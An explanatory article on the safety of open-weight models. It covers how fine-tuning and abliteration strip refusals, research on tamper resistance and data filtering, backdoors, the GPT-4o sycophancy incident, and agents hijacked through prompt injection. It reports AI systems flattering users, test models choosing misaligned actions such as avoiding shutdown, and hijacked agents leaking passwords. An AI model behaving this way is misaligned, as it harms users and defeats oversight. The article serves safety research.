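# Releasing the weights of imperfectly aligned AI models: safety and strategic consequences

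## What is an imperfectly aligned open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. The developer publishes the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves, usually on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such files. From then on the model works without the developer's help or knowledge. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released some of the most capable of these models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have released others. By contrast, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude control the computers their models run on and decide who may use the models and for what.

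Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own premises without sending patient records anywhere, and a university group can study the model's inner workings, which a remote service does not expose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, adds that open weights let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and that they spread the power to shape AI beyond a few firms and countries.

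Release is contentious because the models are imperfectly aligned. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned model behaves as intended in most ordinary use, but it still has serious failures after training, or other people can remove its safeguards (anything meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour). By that standard, probably every capable model now in use, open or closed, is imperfectly aligned.

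### How training puts behaviour into the weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it uses, through multiplication and addition, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights. They fill a 61-gigabyte file, and the model can run on a single high-end graphics processor.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are the short pieces into which the text is split. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The aim is to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over the whole text, where θ is the full set of weights and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the models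 were trained on trillions of tokens and that the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text and has learned facts, languages and programming, but does not consistently answer questions or decline them.

Those habits come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process for ChatGPT. The company first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. Then it runs reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training",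 and it can change a model a great deal. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes all of that model's gains over its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to post-training, since the two share a base model.

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and chemistry, and anyone who has the weights can repeat this kind of training with examples that reward compliance. Another safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training text for gpt-oss so that the models would have less hazardous information to reveal.

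### Open-weight, open-source and closed

In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and information about its training data, so that others could in principle rebuild it. Most models that people call open-source come with much less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer the term "open-weight" for that reason. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which parts the developer shares and under what licence. A closed model is available only through a service whose operator, either the developer or a partner, can monitor, filter and cut off use.

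Writers still use "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts Moonshot AI's Kimi models as both. A Moonshot AI press release quoted by Fortune (2026) called Kimi K3 an "open-source coding model". But the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with not presenting the K3 licence as open source. The licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use, a condition that open-source licences do not allow.

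Access to the weights matters much more for misuse than the licence does, because a licence can forbid a use but cannot prevent it. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes against their terms. Publishing the training data also makes little difference to an attacker, who needs only the weights to run and modify a model. The data are more useful to someone who wants to find out what went into the model.

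### One harmful request, two routes

A man who wants to break into a hospital's computers might ask an AI model to write code that exploits a flaw the hospital has not yet patched.

On a closed service he needs an account, which may require a payment card and proof of identity. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, screens his request and may block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, as it was trained to. If he gets past that with a jailbreak, another classifier can screen the answer. The exchange may also stay in the developer's logs, where staff or software can notice the pattern later and close the account. CBS News describes such a case at Anthropic, which found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts and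 used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. People do jailbreak closed models, and any one of these layers can fail, but the man has to get past all of them each time, while the developer can monitor what he does.

If he downloads a model instead, he needs no account with the developer, and nobody there sees the request. He can choose not to run any filters the developer published with the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes switching them off as trivial. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that companies building on the model may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around OpenAI's services.

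The only safeguards left are those in the file itself, namely the refusal training and any gaps that the developer left in the model's knowledge. If he asks plainly, the model will probably refuse. He can then try as many jailbreaks as he likes without anyone tracking his attempts. He can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. A model's tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo its safeguards. He may not have to do the tampering himself. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a slang word for models whose refusals someone has removed, though many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals.

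Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for casual users, since most people run a model without modifying it. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models the centre had evaluated. But it adds that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist prompts. Jailbreak tests are therefore useful for judging how a model will hold up against users who only prompt it, but give a developer very little evidence about users who tamper with it.

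Hardware limits who can run an open-weight model. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, whereas the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This seems right for people who want to modify such a model and run it privately, but less so for people who only want access. On the day Moonshot AI published the K3 weights, Willison counted seven providers already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Each provider can filter requests and ban customers, as a closed developer would, but customers it turns away can try another.

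### Three kinds of flaw

The word "imperfectly" covers three faults, which differ in who causes the harm and who suffers it.

A safeguard that others can remove is a fault that shows only when a user who means to harm other people exploits it. A model can therefore pass every test of good behaviour and still have this fault. Casper and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. If they are right, every open-weight model is imperfectly aligned in this sense, and training a model to behave better does not by itself change that.

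Bad behaviour can remain after training even though nobody intended it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

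A fault like this harms honest users. In an open-weight model, it also spreads to the products other companies build on the same weights, and Tse and colleagues warn of failures that then appear in many places at once. The gravest failure people worry about is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them.

Hidden behaviour is a fault that someone has deliberately added to a model. In the usual form, a backdoor, the model acts normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers different behaviour, such as writing a security hole into the code it produces. Here the user is the victim. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models more exposed to this because they often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders, and any one participant can add hidden behaviour. Soon after *GLM-5.3*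 was released, its Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. Anyone who uses one of these has to trust whoever made it as well as Z.ai.

The remedies have little in common. Making refusals harder to remove does not fix a backdoor, and testing for flattery does not show how a stranger will modify the model. The causes can overlap, however. Özcan and colleagues note that people who fine-tune a model for innocent purposes can weaken its safeguards without noticing.

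### Why a release cannot be undone

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can later withdraw a closed model or release its weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, because every downloaded copy is complete and works without the original.

A closed developer can still change or withdraw a model after releasing it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and monitored early usage and feedback for two days after completing it. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT puts in front of every conversation, which reduced the worst of the misbehavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which OpenAI reports took about 24 hours, so the update was removed from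 ChatGPT about five days after the first users received it.

Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August of the same year. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that it could not add protections or revoke access after release. The comparison holds even if gpt-oss-120b has no fault as bad as GPT-4o's. If such a fault were found, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, and some would. Hugging Face could take the page down, and Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much harder to get when the main sites stop offering it. Neither step would alter or delete the copies that people already have. OpenAI might also learn of the fault later than it did with GPT-4o, because it cannot monitor how people use a downloaded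 model.

The ability to withdraw a closed model is a limited safeguard. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but it had also overridden its own testers to launch it. Recall helps only if the developer notices the problem and chooses to act, and a closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights. Some users also want the permanence of open weights, because a company that has built its business on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will alter or retire it overnight. Still, a developer has to get the decision to publish weights right the first time, because it cannot recall them as it could a closed model.

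### Releases that changed the question

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to slow a release for safety reasons. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator strong for its time, but published only a small version, citing the danger of automated fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had called the caution excessive, but the staged release established that a developer could treat publication as a safety decision and make it in steps.

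In February 2023, Meta tried to control access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, by giving them only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum, and they spread too widely for Meta to recall them. That July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which weakened the argument that open-weight models were too far behind the best closed ones for their release to matter much. Özcan and colleagues describe R1 as comparable to the closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. The capability lag, meaning the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, had become short enough to worry about. R1 also made it easier to picture a multi-actor future, in which many states, companies, groups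 or individuals hold capable AI and none of them dominates.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, its first open release since GPT-2 according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025). Before the release, the company tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. It also concluded that, in biology, the release would add little to what people could already do with downloadable models. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, and much of the later dispute is about how to measure it.

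Z.ai and Moonshot AI released the weights of new models within six weeks of each other in 2026. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later, under a licence with hardly any conditions (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). NIST judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of a closed model released only four months earlier. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which Fortune described as the largest open-weight language model so far, on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July.

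On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Such skill helps both the people who patch systems and the people who break into them. Security writers use the term "offence-defence balance" for which side gains more from the same effort. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement, compared with almost nine months for OpenAI's GPT-2.

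## Why do safeguards weaken once weights are public, and can they be made to last?

Z.ai wanted time to strengthen GLM-5.3's controls before publishing the model. After release, those controls can protect people only if they survive in the weights when other people modify them. Refusal training mostly does not survive. Since 2023, researchers have looked for safeguards that last longer, and the most promising ones act during pre-training, before the model has learned what its developer wants to keep out.

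### What refusal training leaves in place

By the end of pre-training, a model has learned a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming, some of which could help a person do harm. Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests without deleting this knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, who has led research on safeguards for open-weight models, wrote that after such training "the unsafe knowledge remains in the model's weights". An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything about weapons or malware, and only has to undo the refusal behavior, which the base model never had.

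Safety training also changes a model less than it seems to. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Researchers can compare these probabilities in a model with and without safety training. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all possible tokens v, where p is the probability in the safety-trained model and q the probability in the base model. It is zero where the two models agree. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins. After those tokens, the trained model behaves much like the base model, so little stops a harmful answer once it has begun.

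Training probably produces this shortcut because it scores well. The same paper found that making refusal openings more likely in a model with no safety training made it about as safe as a properly trained one. A developer who tests only ordinary use may therefore not notice the shortcut. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow in this sense.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little further training it took to remove refusals. They tested a small version of Llama 2, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples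 to make these models safe, but a hundred harmful examples or fewer largely undid that work in both. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents. Afterwards the models also complied with harmful requests unlike those in the examples, which is consistent with fine-tuning having removed a general habit of refusing rather than only teaching a few bad answers.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions also made them more likely to answer harmful requests, though less so than harmful fine-tuning did. They suggest two causes. A model may forget part of its earlier training as it learns something new, and training for helpfulness can conflict with training for caution. A company that adapts a model to tutor schoolchildren would discover that its refusals had weakened only if it tested them again.

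Other groups soon got similar results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists one that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for under $200, and another that removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable where the developer sells fine-tuning, but the developer can screen the training examples or shut down the service. Tse and colleagues point out that with open weights, a single modified copy can spread to many users, most of whom could not have made it themselves.

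*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal depended on one "direction" in each chat model studied. A direction is a pattern in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and the pattern can be stronger or weaker. Suppressing this direction left the models largely unable to refuse the 100 harmful instructions in a standard test, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions.

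Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of such directions, and another by Zhao and colleagues that separated recognising harm from refusing. In the second study, a model that a jailbreak had tricked into complying could still represent the request internally as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Suppressing one direction left other components of refusal in place. But strengthening or weakening any of the directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, which the paper traces to a core that all the kinds share. The finding that matters for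 open weights, that someone can disable the structures behind refusal while leaving the model's knowledge intact, has held up better than the idea of a single direction.

### Training a model to withstand tampering

Developers can try to train a model so that fine-tuning does not remove its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method for this called TAR. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how much of the harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack recovers less of it. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR both to refusals and to knowledge useful for making weapons. Earlier safeguards failed after a few steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues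 reported that theirs held after hundreds of steps.

Other researchers found TAR less durable. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined several such defences and cautioned against relying on them in their current state. According to a later review by O'Brien and colleagues, both this study and a 2025 study by Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Testing is part of the difficulty, because a fine-tuning attack has many settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the length of training, and a defence can appear strong under one combination but fail under another. The inventor of a defence tests a limited number of combinations, while an attacker who has the weights can keep trying until something works.

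Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the defences, the best result known to Casper's team is resistance for several hundred training steps, while ordinary safety training fails within dozens. The gap between the reported and independent results is hard to judge because one step can cover many examples. Defences that last longer also tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it less worth releasing.

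By 2026 critics had found that some of these defences failed even without fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper for that year's ICML conference, tested recent defences against simpler attacks that needed fewer resources. Attack success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test. At the low end the defence still stopped most attempts, but the paper concludes that these methods "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that surviving fine-tuning was always too narrow a goal, because someone running a model on their own machine can interfere with it in other ways and may not need to retrain it.

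Some defences target the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning methods try to remove a subject from a finished model, and the related method of circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations when they begin to represent a forbidden subject. Casper and colleagues also describe attempts to teach a model false facts about dangerous procedures, so that its answers would be useless to an attacker. The false beliefs don't carry over reliably to differently worded questions, and can disturb other things the model has learned. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is "far too early to dismiss" unlearning and tamper-resistant designs. That is a fair reason to fund the research, but it gives a developer deciding about a release today very little to rely on.

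### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead kept the dangerous material out of pre-training altogether. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, first posted the study in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied what they filtered out of the training data. For safety, they used a stand-in for the dangerous material, choosing biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

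The researchers' filter had two stages. First, a text search looked for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. That cleared more than 90% of the documents with almost no computing. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest and removed those it classed as dangerous. This took about 0.83% of the computing used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless.

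The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they had to complete the answer without seeing a list of options. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge because the weights contained nothing for it to uncover.

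Stephen Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Its further training used 300 million tokens, about one two-thousandth of the models' original training data. A later paper by Casper and colleagues estimates that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands, but they hope that good training material will be hard to find. The biology dataset they used belongs to a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including tests. From this they infer that good training material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that a truly dangerous dataset may be even harder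 to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is. It would probably stop an amateur but is much less likely to stop a state laboratory, and it would no longer stop anyone once a capable attacker had published the result.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model trained without material on a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An open-weight model connected to a search engine could find such passages. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts this way, but only until the researchers also fine-tuned them. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. It is unclear how much help a model gives in this way, since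 a user who already has the right paper could read it directly. Human experts are better than novices at searching the literature in their own field, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, so filtering might still make a model a worse research assistant. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

The study is also limited because its models were small by current standards, were not trained as chat assistants, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. How well filtering works also seems to depend on how a developer does it. In worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers found its own biology filtering ineffective. Developers rarely report in model cards how much text a filter removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another did not.

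### Pushing a subject out during pre-training

Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers applied them during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this idea in *DETER*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They argue that filtering out documents gives the model no signal about the subject itself, so the model can still piece some of it together from the remaining text. They therefore used part of the removed text to push the model away from the subject.

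In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the model's prediction error on the text the developer kept, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the step size. After every 50 ordinary steps, training included one step on medical text with the sign reversed, θ + cη∇L(θ), where c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Each reversed step made the model slightly worse at predicting medical writing.

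Then they fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each one needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. They compared suppression with filtering whole documents, hiding individual medical words, and applying an unlearning method called RMU after filtered pre-training.

| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Tokens needed to undo it, 1.03 billion weights |
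|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Hiding medical words | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger model size, an attacker had to do 20 times as much work against suppression as against filtering alone, compared with three times as much at the smaller size. If that trend continued, the method would suit the large models that people worry about most, but the trend is based on four model sizes, none above about a billion weights. Suppression barely reduced general ability, but it reduced ability in biology, the field closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

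Even two million tokens is a tiny amount of text. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the figure for plain filtering is 100,000 tokens here and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up long before it can answer questions about their content. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions instead, the suppressed models still did worse than the merely filtered ones at the end of the longest attacks, but no longer did worse than the models trained with medical words hidden. The multiples within each study are informative, but the token counts are not comparable between studies.

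A related technique trains a model so that its knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 study of models for biology, notes that this has an advantage over filtering because one training run yields both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The study also cites evidence that excluded material can be put back. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left certain viral genomes out of its training, but later fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities they had meant to limit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states the general objection in its title. Leaving data out makes an ability harder to acquire, but does not prove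 that acquiring it is hard enough.

### Why filtering suits biology better than refusals or hacking

Filtering's success with biology was surprising because it had done badly elsewhere. Two earlier teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data, and after safety training some of their models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of one team's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

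Their explanation, which they offer as speculation, separates knowledge from propensities. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of all documents. A model that has never seen those documents can't work out the facts from a handful of examples, so an attacker has to supply them. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request requires no special facts, so any model that has learned to use language can do both, and a few examples are enough to bring the behaviour out. Filtering may even backfire, since a model that has read little harmful text may be worse at recognising it.

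Refusal is an extreme case. Developers cannot make a model decline harmful requests by filtering examples of compliance out of its training data, because the model must follow instructions to be useful.

Filtering training data may not work well against hacking, even though hacking is a matter of knowledge and skill, because patching a security flaw and exploiting it require largely the same understanding of how software fails. Much of that understanding comes from ordinary code and bug reports, which also teach a model to program. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model's ability to program, which is one of the main things developers sell. Filtering may also come too early in training. If the post-training that improved GLM-5.3 also produced the hacking skill that made Z.ai delay releasing the weights,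 filtering the pre-training data would not have prevented that gain in skill.

Casper and colleagues also think the evidence so far suggests that filters last longer when they remove a whole field of science or engineering rather than a niche topic. One likely reason is that a model can fill a small gap using related material in its training data. But the filters that last longest also remove the most legitimate knowledge. A university that wants an open model for research on infectious disease would have to use a different model or fine-tune the missing biology back in.

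### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also try to shape a model's propensities by adding text to its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note that the internet is full of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this writing may imitate those systems when it is told that it is an AI assistant.

The team tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion weights and wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned course of action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The misaligned choice always offered a practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown. After ordinary pre-training, the model picked it 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the training text, the figure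 fell to 31%. When they left that discussion in and added artificial documents about AI systems that face such choices and behave well, it fell to 9%. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

The researchers wrote these documents around the test scenarios, so the model might simply have learned the answers. To check for this, they set aside 1,503 questions for which they wrote no documents. The rate of misaligned choices on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, which is good evidence that the effect is more general. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51% on the first set of questions but had no effect on the questions set aside. The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes AI worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that good examples make it better.

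The benefit lasted through post-training. After both models had the same chat and safety training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the documents only in the last 1% or so of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model with little extra training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability dropped by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this drop minor, but companies that compete on such scores may disagree.

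Choosing well between two written options is very different from acting well over hours of work with real tools, which these models were too weak to be tested on. For open weights, the most important question is how a model behaves after tampering. The paper reports that the good tendencies survived harmless fine-tuning, but not that they withstood a deliberate attack, and it notes that there are simpler ways to make a misaligned model. The method also did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that training on narrowly unsafe data can cause. Alignment pre-training may well give honest users a better model, but there is no good reason yet to expect it to hinder an attacker, especially if propensities are as easy to change as O'Brien and colleagues suspect.

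### Unsolved problems and slow adoption

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight safety, including six on training data and methods and four on testing. Most studies of tamper resistance test only fine-tuning, although compressing a model, merging it with another or deleting some of its weights can also damage its safeguards. Researchers also have no agreed unit for the strength of an attack, and report it in steps, tokens or compute. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say whether developers can build in enough resistance to form a meaningful barrier.

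A developer could release a model partly before releasing it fully. One way is to publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own servers. Users' machines would then have to exchange data with the servers for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing weights. Another way is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods work for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

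Developers can build a watermark into the weights so that investigators can recognise a model after release, but compressing or fine-tuning the model can make the watermark undetectable. Investigators can also compare models' weights to infer which models descend from which. Mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and investigators would still struggle with models blended from several parents.

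Developers report using few of the existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded language-model family that each of ten leading organisations released in 2025. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in some cases only for the later stages of training, where it probably does less to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported how its model behaved after deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Developers may do more than they report, and the survey dates from October 2025, before the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Casper and colleagues see limited incentives for companies to invest in research on tamper resistance, since even a successful safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point.

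## What flaws does a released model pass on to people who use it honestly?

Tamper resistance matters when a user wants to do harm, but honest users face other risks. If a company downloads a model to sort its email, a stranger may be able to turn the model against the company, or the model may already contain something that will harm it. Closed models have such flaws too, but open release changes who can find them and how long unrepaired copies stay in use.

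### Agents that obey strangers

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, that carries out a task over several steps. It often reads text written by people its user has never met. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, such as in an invoice, to try to make the agent follow them. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow only the user's instructions, but the training doesn't always work.

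NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, is the best-known comparison of Chinese and American models on this point. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

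Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that, in the full evaluation, attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. NIST's summary gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss, the only open-weight model in the American group, so the gap may have more to do with how much each developer invested in security than with whether it published the weights.

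NIST presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. But CAISI has since reported a favourable result for a Chinese model too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models as office assistants with simulated email, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best on each model in practice cases, and then measured how often that attack succeeded in new cases. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

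However, a developer can train a model to resist publicly known attacks, and CAISI had concluded from earlier experiments that new attacks can expose weaknesses in systems that resist the old ones. It therefore also used an automated system to create attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered a single malicious task, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" sturdier than other open-weight models.

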